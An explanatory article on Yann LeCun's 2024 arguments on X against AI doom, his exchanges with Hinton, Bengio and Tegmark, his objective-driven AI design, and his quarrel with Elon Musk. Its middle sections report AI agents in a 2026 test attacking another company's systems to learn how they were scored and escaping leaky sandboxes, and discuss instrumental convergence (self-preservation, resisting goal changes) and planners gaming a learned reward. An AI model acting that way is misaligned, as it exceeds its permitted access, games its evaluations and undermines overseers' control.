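# Yann LeCun's 2024 arguments on X against AI doom, and his quarrel with Elon Musk

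## Who was Yann LeCun arguing with in 2024, and why on X?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the branch of AI in which layered networks of simple computing units learn from examples. In 2024 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. He argued on the social network X that year that AI was not about to threaten humanity's existence, and that companies should release powerful models openly. His opponents were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the highest prize in computing, campaigners for AI safety, the heads of rival companies, and Elon Musk, who owned X.

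LeCun's authority in these arguments came from work he had begun in the 1980s. After a postdoctoral year under Hinton in Toronto, he joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional neural networks. These networks pass the same small filters over every part of an image, so a filter that learns to detect a pen stroke in one corner will detect it anywhere. Later layers combine the strokes into letters and digits. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, widely deployed a check-reading system he helped develop. LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003, and in 2013 he also took charge of Facebook's new AI research laboratory. The Association for Computing Machinery gave LeCun, Hinton and Bengio its 2018 Turing Award for what the citation called "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*). Reporters often call the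 three men the "godfathers of AI".

### The terms of the dispute

*Existential risk* from AI is the risk that it will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment or a flood of convincing fake videos would be harmful but not existential. *AI doom* is an informal term, often used by critics, for the prediction that advanced AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% takes existential risk seriously but does not predict doom.

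Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on *large language models* (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. LeCun and his critics disagreed about, among other things, whether LLMs lead to AGI.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta released its Llama models this way. LeCun usually called this "open source", although a developer can publish a model's weights and still keep the training data private. A developer cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them, which is why both supporters and opponents of open release thought it so important.

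### How the three laureates came to disagree

As late as 2022, LeCun and Hinton were both defending deep learning against critics who thought it had stalled. They split the following year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. Bengio and Musk signed it. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, recorded a conversation opposing the pause, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

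Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio had less to give up, since he was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant (Fortune, 2023). He had warned for years about more immediate problems such as job losses, automated weapons and biased data.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence that urged the world to make preventing extinction by AI one of its priorities, as it does with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director,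 said the statement was kept short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could still sign it. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thought extinction was, or of which laws they wanted.

Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had "no question" that machines would one day outsmart people. He thought this was many years off, and that engineers would make such machines safe, as they had done with turbojets. He therefore accepted that superhuman AI was possible, though both his critics and his admirers have sometimes written as if he denied it.

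### The Munk debate

LeCun and Bengio debated on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Von Wendt (2023) summarized the four positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, while admitting to a strong bias toward Bengio and Tegmark. In his summary, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible once researchers had found some missing elements, and compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human ability for a long time, and considered the worry ungrounded speculation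 that distracted from present harms.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also favored the motion, thought that the speakers had partly talked past one another. In *Munk AI debate* he wrote that LeCun saw no existential risk because people would solve the safety problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared the risk to fire in a city. An outsider can call it a small problem because fire codes and fire departments keep it small, but the fire chief has to think about it constantly. If that is right, much of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio was about how hard it would be to design a safe system, and how reliably companies would avoid building an unsafe one. Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept shifting from whether the risk existed to what governments should do about it. LeCun's posts also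 often combine claims about the technology with claims about regulation.

The vote settled little. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI posed an existential threat, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote later by email. In the final tally, 64% supported the motion, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A change that small could easily have come from differences in who answered the email.

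### The exchanges of autumn 2023

In October LeCun wrote a Facebook post asking experts who doubted the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio debated him there, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. By the end of the month, shortly before the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit, the argument had moved to X and grown sharper. The news site DailyAI reproduced many of the posts with their dates.

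On 29 October Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms" and wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the warnings of people like Hinton and Bengio. LeCun replied that the lobbyists were Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, or bending an industry's rules to suit the companies already in it. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. Hassabis rejected the accusation of regulatory capture in a television interview.

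Ng made a similar charge in the *Australian Financial Review*, saying that large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton answered on 31 October that he had left Google in order to speak about the threat, which he called a "datapoint" against this theory. LeCun then replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted AI research "under lock and key". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quoted this reply the next day. Hinton also posted, somewhat sarcastically, that people might as well open-source nuclear weapons to make them safer.

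The word "inadvertently" in LeCun's reply is important because his complaint was about the effect of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, and it could be correct even if both men were entirely sincere. Hinton had given up his post at Google and Bengio had never worked for a technology giant, so neither fitted a story about companies inventing a danger for profit. The complaint also left open whether they were right about the danger. If an employer's interest is a reason for suspicion, that suspicion also applied to LeCun, the only one of the three still working for a large technology company.

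LeCun was less consistent about the executives. On 31 October he praised Meta as the one big company that was "not lying about AI existential risk". In a further comment quoted by VentureBeat, he said that "lying" was not a word he had used, and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. He thought a superiority complex led them to believe that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. On 1 November he said that regulating products was fine, and necessary in life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but he opposed regulating research and development, above all through limits on computing power. Around the same time, he posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about people who disagree on important things and remain good friends.

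A second round followed in late November. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning and not a neutral observer, wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that it was about whether deep learning systems understand anything and how governments should regulate them. He thought LeCun had a better case than Hinton on understanding, where Hinton offered only an intuition, but that LeCun had no plausible argument on regulation and risk, "just a hope". In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, which dates the exchange on understanding to 25 November, he added that LeCun had come round to Marcus's own long-held view that LLMs understand only superficially.

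The regulatory half of the quarrel concerned the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had just objected to its rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was leading the lobbying for Mistral, a French AI company he had co-founded. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that on 26 November Tegmark told O on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios. LeCun defended O. According to The Innovator's *News In Context*, LeCun also opposed Hinton and Bengio over the AI Act. The three were divided the same way in the California fight of 2024.

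### Why X, and what kind of record it left

LeCun also argued elsewhere, but X had the readers. AI researchers were already using it to follow new work. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) describes their community as much more active there than those of other fields, and draws on two accounts that had together shared about ten thousand papers. Executives, campaigners and reporters read the same posts, so a reply to Hinton could become a news story the next day.

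Public figures, including Musk's critics, have kept using X, according to Axios' *X's enduring gravitational pull* (2026), though many commentators dismissed the site after Musk bought it, then called Twitter, in 2022. The AI community has stayed too. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) gives the example of two Anthropic employees whose posts set off a wave of news coverage about the dangers of AI. Musk took part in the AI debate as well as owning the site. He had signed the pause letter and had his own AI company, xAI.

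Much of LeCun's case exists only as short replies to other people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes this as typical of critics of existential-risk arguments, who have mostly written posts, blogs and opinion pieces, with hardly any scholarly papers developing their position systematically. News articles quote the posts only in part. DailyAI's copy of LeCun's answer to Tegmark, for example, breaks off at the word "If". Some of the missing text appears in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, which quotes LeCun's plea for AI platforms to be "open source and freely available".

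Summaries of what people said are riskier to rely on than fragments of their own words. In April 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Zvi Mowshowitz copied the thread into *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*. One reader objected that a post Mowshowitz had linked to did not make the claim of "zero threat" attributed to LeCun. Others cited further posts that came close to it, and Mowshowitz changed the line. Summaries have also misstated views on the other side. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio then wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

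Some scholars handle the problem by citing archived copies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), for example, includes permanent links in its references to individual posts. For LeCun's 2024 posts, the safest evidence is likewise the exact wording with a date.

### The year 2024 in outline

- **January:** LeCun and Ng spoke at Davos on a panel recorded in World Economic Forum's *The expanding universe of generative models*.
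- **February:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill to place safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models.
- **Late May and June:** LeCun and Musk quarreled on X.
- **Summer:** LeCun campaigned against SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio supported.
- **29 September:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

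## Why did LeCun think AI would not destroy humanity?

LeCun explained his reasons most fully in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* is the official record. A listener who disagreed with parts of the interview checked some of LeCun's figures in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. On X, LeCun defended the same views piece by piece. His four main arguments were that it was too early to worry, that engineers would make AI safe as they had made jets safe, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that a new design of AI would stay within limits that people set.

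### It is too early to worry

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI, almost certainly Jan Leike, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike had helped lead the company's work on that problem, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #64* reported his resignation that month. LeCun replied on X that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something "smarter than a house cat". He also blamed the sense of urgency on "an extremely distorted view of reality", in a part of the post quoted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*.

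LeCun reasoned that nobody can work out how to control a machine without some idea of its design, and in 2024 nobody had a design for a machine as intelligent as a cat, let alone a person. He therefore thought it was too early to treat the control of superhuman AI as urgent.

LeCun based his claim about cats on four abilities: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. A cat has some of each, but LeCun told Fridman that LLMs had none of them, or had them only in a very primitive form. He did not count an LLM's huge store of facts as intelligence.

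He supported this with a calculation. Developers train an LLM on roughly 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. The total is about 10^15 bytes, or fifty times as much as the LLM's text. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting in the world. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* cited an estimate for the optic nerve that was ten times lower, and noted that the signal probably contains far less useful information than the raw count. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child or an LLM learns.

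LeCun also argued that an LLM's answer is more likely to go off course the longer it gets, because the LLM produces one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that *n* tokens all stay on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 500 tokens has less than 1%. LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption". That assumption fails if the system can notice a mistake and correct it. He also pointed out that an LLM uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Developers have since got around much of this by having models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens and therefore more computation.

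LeCun expected human-level AI to take at least a decade, and probably much longer. In a *Wall Street Journal* article of 11 October 2024, quoted by Mind Matters, he called the idea that AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger people "complete B.S." According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, Bengio told the newspaper that he hoped LeCun was right, but that governments should not leave protecting the public to competing companies.

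Bengio had given a fuller answer in July, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He agreed that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned less well than people. But most AI researchers, himself included, had expected the abilities of ChatGPT to be decades away, so he did not trust anyone's confidence about the next step. Laws and treaties can also take years or decades to put in place, so if the timing of that step is uncertain, it makes sense to start preparing before anyone has a finished design.

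He added that AI could become dangerous without having every human ability. A system as good as the best AI researchers would be enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to build a better system.

LeCun replied that progress would be gradual. He told Fridman that human-level AI was "not going to be an event", and that people had been wrongly saying it was close for 12 or 15 years. He expected systems as smart as a cat or a parrot to come first, and engineers to learn from those.

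The evidence since then is mixed, but on reasoning it has gone against him. While still at Meta, he said of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, that "nobody knows how to do it", speaking on a World Economic Forum panel. By late 2026, agents built on LLMs often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026 (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*).

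LeCun has partly adjusted his claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told James Manyika, a Google executive, that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He called these systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their search very primitive. His claim about pure LLMs may still be right, but it is less reassuring because the leading companies no longer rely on them.

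LeCun has a better case on perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. LeCun would expect roughly this pattern from systems that learned mainly from language. However, the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and the best models still answered nearly all of them correctly on a single try.

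LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development, the areas where AI has progressed most. He said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI otherwise only replays accumulated human knowledge, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Much of AI research is mathematics and software, so the route to danger that Bengio described may not require a machine that can clear a dinner table, one of LeCun's favorite examples of what AI cannot do.

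### Engineers will make AI safe, as they did with jets

In late May 2024, in a post that drew a reply from Musk, LeCun wrote on X that people design and build AI and could make it safe before using it widely, as they had done with turbojets. LeCun, whose father was an aeronautical engineer, had long favored this comparison. According to Fortune (2023), he said in June 2023 that asking about AI safety was like asking someone in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which nobody had yet invented.

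LeCun argued that people design AI, so they can choose how it works and when to release it. Engineers had made other complicated and dangerous machines extremely reliable through patient refinement, and he concluded that they could do the same with AI. He told Fridman that no general principle had made turbojets safe, and that manufacturers such as General Electric had no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. He thought better AI would likewise be safer.

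This argument depends heavily on the choice of example. Turbojets are familiar today because engineers managed to make them safe. Someone who chose passenger airships instead could argue that engineers sometimes fail and the public has to give up the technology. To know what usually happens, one would have to count the failures too, and even then AI might not resemble the average case.

Jets did not become safe before they were widely used. When LeCun compared AI to jets in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun* added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and designers could change the next aircraft. Nobody would be able to do that after an existential catastrophe. The comparison therefore supports LeCun's argument only if AI's early failures are small enough to survive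 and plain enough to notice.

LeCun told Lex Fridman it was "ridiculous" to suppose that getting a safety limit slightly wrong would kill everyone, since engineers would see the fault and correct it. He also argued that if one group's AI went rogue, other people's well-behaved systems could act as a police force against it. In 2023, TechSpot reported, he said that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

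Bengio doubted all of this. Drug and fossil fuel companies have gone on selling harmful products when safety conflicted with profit, and he saw no reason to expect better from AI companies. He also argued that using good AI systems to police bad ones would help little if attacking were easier than defending. His main example was a biological weapon, which an attacker could prepare in secret and release before anyone had a cure. He did think aviation's regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, was flexible enough to be a model for AI.

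In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun took the comparison further. 박 quotes him as saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. Such standards are much of what Bengio was asking for, although the two disagree about who should set them and how soon.

### Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

"There's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over," LeCun told TIME, adding that the cleverest people are seldom the ones who want to lead. He thinks many people confuse intelligence with ambition when they fear that AI smarter than humans would take over, as humans did because they were smarter than other animals. In his account, evolution gave the drive to dominate to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans live mostly alone and lack it, though they are nearly as smart as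 people. AI does not evolve in a social group, so he argues it will have no such drive unless someone builds it in.

LeCun's point about motives is sound but limited, and it holds even if he is wrong about orangutans. It is a reply to people who assume that any intelligent being must want power for its own sake.

LeCun's better-informed critics argue that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources, avoid being switched off and stop people from changing the goal, because these make success more likely. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes illustrates it with a quip from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot would therefore have a reason to protect itself,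 even with no instinct for survival. Bengio made the same argument, and added that a few people might give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

When Fridman asked about badly chosen goals, LeCun said that "of course" they could have unintended results, and that engineers would correct the safety limits as they went along. His answer to instrumental convergence therefore depends on whether those limits would work.

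METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had attacked another company's systems during a test in 2026, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scoring them.

Critics can say that this is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone but still did harm as a step toward another goal. LeCun can reply that wanting to learn about a score is very different from wanting to control humanity, and that the attack was a failure of containment. In October he told Fortune that agents had gone rogue because their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software, were leaky (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Better sandboxes might well have prevented the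 harm. But the incident favors his critics on the question of what AI would try to do, which was the subject of his argument, because a leak explains only how the agents got out.

### A different design would keep AI within limits

LeCun agreed with his critics that LLMs were not controllable. Developers *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on examples of good answers, but he told Fridman that no set of examples could cover the enormous range of things people might type. He wanted to replace LLMs with what he called *objective-driven AI*. It would work roughly as follows:

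1. The system turns what its cameras and other sensors detect into a summary of the present state of the world, *s*(*t*). The summary leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet that is not yet in view.
2. It considers an action, *a*(*t*). Its *world model* predicts the state that would follow, *s*(*t*+1). By repeating this step, it can predict the result of a whole series of actions.
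3. A *cost function* gives that result a score, with low numbers for good outcomes. Part of the score measures how far the system is from completing its task. Other parts are the limits, or "guardrails", such as obeying people unless this would hurt someone else.
4. The system searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost, begins to carry it out, and plans again as it sees what happens.

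Planning has to happen at several levels. Someone traveling from New York to Paris first plans to reach the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up from their chair. Nobody plans the whole journey as a list of muscle movements. LeCun admitted to Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to find such levels on its own.

The safety argument follows from the third and fourth steps. If the system acts only by minimizing its cost function, and engineers write the limits into that function, every plan it adopts will take the limits into account. LeCun told TIME that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke them. This is a stronger guarantee than fine-tuning provides, because the limits would apply to each new decision, even one very different from the training examples.

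Someone still has to write the limits correctly. LeCun's design paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, puts the system's basic drives in the "intrinsic cost", a part of the cost function that the system cannot alter by learning. The paper suggests including pain, hunger and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and in other people's joy. Byrnes argued that the first three would give the system reasons to seek control, since a robot that feels hunger when its battery runs low would rather not depend on people to recharge it.

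Byrnes thought a drive to be kind would be even harder to build, because nobody knows how to write one as code. Engineers might have people label videos by how happy the humans in them look, then train a network to give similar scores. But the planner would search for whatever scored highest. It might find that drugging people scored very well, or that an oddly textured film of smiling faces scored even better. A second network, which learns to estimate the future cost of a plan, could misjudge unusual plans in the same way. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests design changes that might deal with these problems.

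Bengio argued more generally that if people give an AI a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language, there is no problem as long as the goal is easy to achieve under every reasonable reading of the rule. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find one that follows the rule's wording but violates its purpose. LeCun had told TIME that designing guardrails was somewhat like designing laws for people, and therefore less difficult than others claimed. Bengio made the same comparison, but noted that corporate lawyers find loopholes in laws. He also objected that engineers don't design an AI's behavior directly, only how it learns.

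LeCun conceded much of this. He told Fridman that there was no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof of safety, and that a planning system could go wrong because its objective was not what people wanted or because its world model was inaccurate. He expected engineers to find such faults and fix them one by one. Byrnes worried that if researchers learned to build the capable parts first, they might publish a recipe for powerful AI that is indifferent to people before anyone had a recipe for AI that cares about them. LeCun's design has an advantage over an LLM because it gives engineers a definite place to put the limits, but it does not specify what those limits should be.

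Nobody has yet tested LeCun's argument on a powerful system of the type he proposes, and the leading agents of 2026 are still built on LLMs. Even a perfect version of his design would protect people only if companies adopted it. He has also become less worried about the systems companies use now. According to 박, he said in Seoul that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Fridman about the limits of fine-tuning.

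### LeCun's views since leaving Meta

LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Within a month he was in talks to raise money for a new company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is trying to build the world models he had been calling for, and he is its executive chairman. In a July 2026 talk, he explained the move and called LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has been more careful at other times, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* quotes him as saying that LLMs are useful tools, and a dead end only for someone who wants human-level AI or better.

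LeCun has not softened his view on existential risk. In May 2026 he called predictions of AI disaster "extremely destructive", and said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, also quotes him advising people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. LeCun now has a financial interest too, since his company, AMI Labs, will be worth much more if he is right that LLMs are a dead end.

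In October LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Dario Amodei was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Eleven days later, in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said current systems were not smart enough to control humanity.

LeCun still says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every field. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss", and that for a long time scientists would direct AI as professors direct doctoral students. He noted one difference, that a professor wants the student to become independent in the end.

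## What did LeCun and Musk quarrel about?

LeCun and Musk quarreled mainly about Musk's forecasts, secrecy, politics and treatment of scientists. Existential risk came up several times, but neither man argued about it at length. They had been quarreling online since at least 2017, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk is being mocked by Meta's AI chief* (2024).

### How soon would AI overtake people?

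In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029. LeCun answered "No" and wrote that if Musk were right, AI systems could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice, "like any 17-year-old". Business Today (2024) reported the reply on 20 March, and LeCun (2024) used the same example eight days later in slides for a talk at Harvard. LeCun also expected machines to surpass people eventually, so he and Musk disagreed only about when it would happen.

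Musk's deadline varied slightly. Fortune (2024) reported that in April he expected AI smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year". Shibu (2024), in *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, quoted a looser version from the same month, "probably next year, within two years". Both deadlines had passed by the end of April 2026. By then AI was extremely good at mathematics and programming, but less reliable at perception, so Musk's first forecast was wrong unless "smarter" covers only the subjects AI is best at. The 2029 forecast is still open and is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024, though nobody has said how to measure the intelligence of all humans combined.

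LeCun's driving test also has a weakness, because it measures how quickly a machine learns rather than how much it can do once trained. An AI system that needed a million hours of practice could still end up a better driver or hacker than any teenager. LeCun was right that the machines of 2024 learned far less efficiently than people, but that alone could not show how capable they would be in 2025.

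### The job advertisement

In late May LeCun posted his comparison of AI with turbojets, and Musk replied that LeCun should prepare to be regulated. They didn't discuss what governments should do about AI any more directly than this.

The main quarrel started with a job advertisement. On 26 May, Musk's company xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the deal valued the company at $24 billion. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shared a link to its careers page. Musk then invited people to join if they believed in "our mission of understanding the universe", which he said required a rigorous pursuit of the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness".

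LeCun replied with an advertisement of his own, for people who could "stand a boss" like Musk. Such a boss, he wrote, claims that:

- the problem they are working on "will be solved next year (no pressure)";
- their work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused (yay, vacation for 6 months!)";
- he wants the truth, yet he "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform".

The vacation was a joke about the six-month pause that Musk had called for in 2023.

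The quarrel almost certainly began on Monday 27 May. The copy of LeCun's post embedded by Gizmodo (2024) has that date, and Business Insider reported on the Monday that both men had posted that day. VentureBeat and Albergotti (2024) both date the start to the Sunday, which may come from the funding announcement.

One user told LeCun that this was "not a good look". He answered that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellites, but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype". Another asked why he didn't start his own AI company. He replied that he was "a scientist, not a business or product person", though he did start one after leaving Meta. Musk commented that LeCun was "just following orders". Tesla Oracle's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist barges Elon Musk’s xAI job posting on X* took this to mean orders from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

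Musk also asked, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun said he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022, and asked what Musk had done. Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" LeCun said Musk was now acting like his boss, according to Business Today's *‘I very much dislike his vengeful politics’* (2024).

Eighty papers in 29 months is about one every eleven days, which is only possible for someone who shares the work with many students and colleagues. The number shows that LeCun was still active in research, but it doesn't measure the quality of that research. Marcus thought Musk had missed his chance to ask whether any of the papers mattered. Jeffrey Funk argued in Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* (2024) that LeCun should instead have talked about the advances he had made.

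LeCun also brought up his most famous work, convolutional networks, the image-reading design he had developed at Bell Labs. He wrote that every driving assistance system used them. Musk said that Tesla, his car company, no longer used them much. LeCun was "curious to know" how Tesla's software could make sense of camera images in real time without them. Musk's statement could have been true, because engineers can also build image systems from transformers, the newer kind of network behind LLMs, but only people inside Tesla could check it. LeCun's broader point did not depend on which networks Tesla used in 2024. He argued that products like Tesla's grow out of years of research published by other people, and that progress "would slow to a crawl" if they stopped publishing.

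SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) treated the exchange about Tesla as the end of the fight "for now". LeCun called the whole quarrel "holiday fun".

### The post of 2 June and the break over Fauci

The quarrel continued for another week. On Sunday 2 June LeCun posted a long statement of his opinion of Musk. He began with praise, saying that he owned two Teslas and also liked Musk's "positions on open source and patents" (reproduced in Entireweb, 2024). xAI had made the model behind its chatbot, Grok, publicly available that March. LeCun and Musk partly agreed on open source, the AI policy question LeCun cared about most.

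LeCun then complained that secrecy "hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort". He accused Musk of telling the public "blatantly false predictions", such as "AGI next year", "1 million robotaxis by 2020" and "AGI will kill us all, lets pause". He also objected to Musk's conspiracy theories and to what he called dangerous political opinions. Musk responded with a meme parodying the post.

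The complaint about robotaxis was the easiest to check. Musk promised investors robotaxis in 2019, and Tesla had not delivered any by June 2024, according to Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions*. Tesla has since started a service without human supervisors, which covered the Austin area by 2026, according to Tesla Oracle. LeCun, who still drives a Tesla, told CNBC in June 2026 that its Full Self-Driving software was useful but not really full self-driving.

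On Monday 3 June, Anthony Fauci, a leading figure in the American response to Covid-19, testified before a congressional committee. Musk, who had called for Fauci's prosecution, asked on X why Democrats loved Fauci so much. He also unfollowed LeCun, who guessed that the reason was "my tweet in defense of Anthony Fauci". LeCun added, in somewhat ruder words, that calling for Fauci's imprisonment was "pretty high up on the scale" of hostility to science. Musk wrote the same day that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

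### Does research have to be published to count as science?

The part of the quarrel that interested other scientists began on Tuesday 28 May, when LeCun wrote, "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science." He added that people who turned unpublished research into a product might die rich, but they would be "a bit bitter and largely forgotten". A *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by EMEA Tribune (2024) described the argument that followed.

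Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, objected to LeCun's "extreme arrogance and elitism". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took LeCun's side and called scientists who publish openly "the cornerstone of technological progress". Each man's opinion suited his business, since Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and a weapons company has to keep much of its research secret.

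Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who explains science to the public, pointed out that "publish" can mean putting a paper in a scientific journal or simply making the work public, and that people were confusing the two. According to 4gravitons' *Does Science Require Publication?*, her view was that science does not need journals in principle, though scientists usually need them in practice. She thought making work public was still essential.

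This distinction answers some of the objections. Funk, for example, described how *Nature* rejected a 2005 paper by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman within 24 hours, followed by *Science* and *Cell*. The research later won a Nobel Prize. The story is a good reason not to let a few journals decide what counts as science, but it does not show that Karikó and Weissman could have kept their results to themselves.

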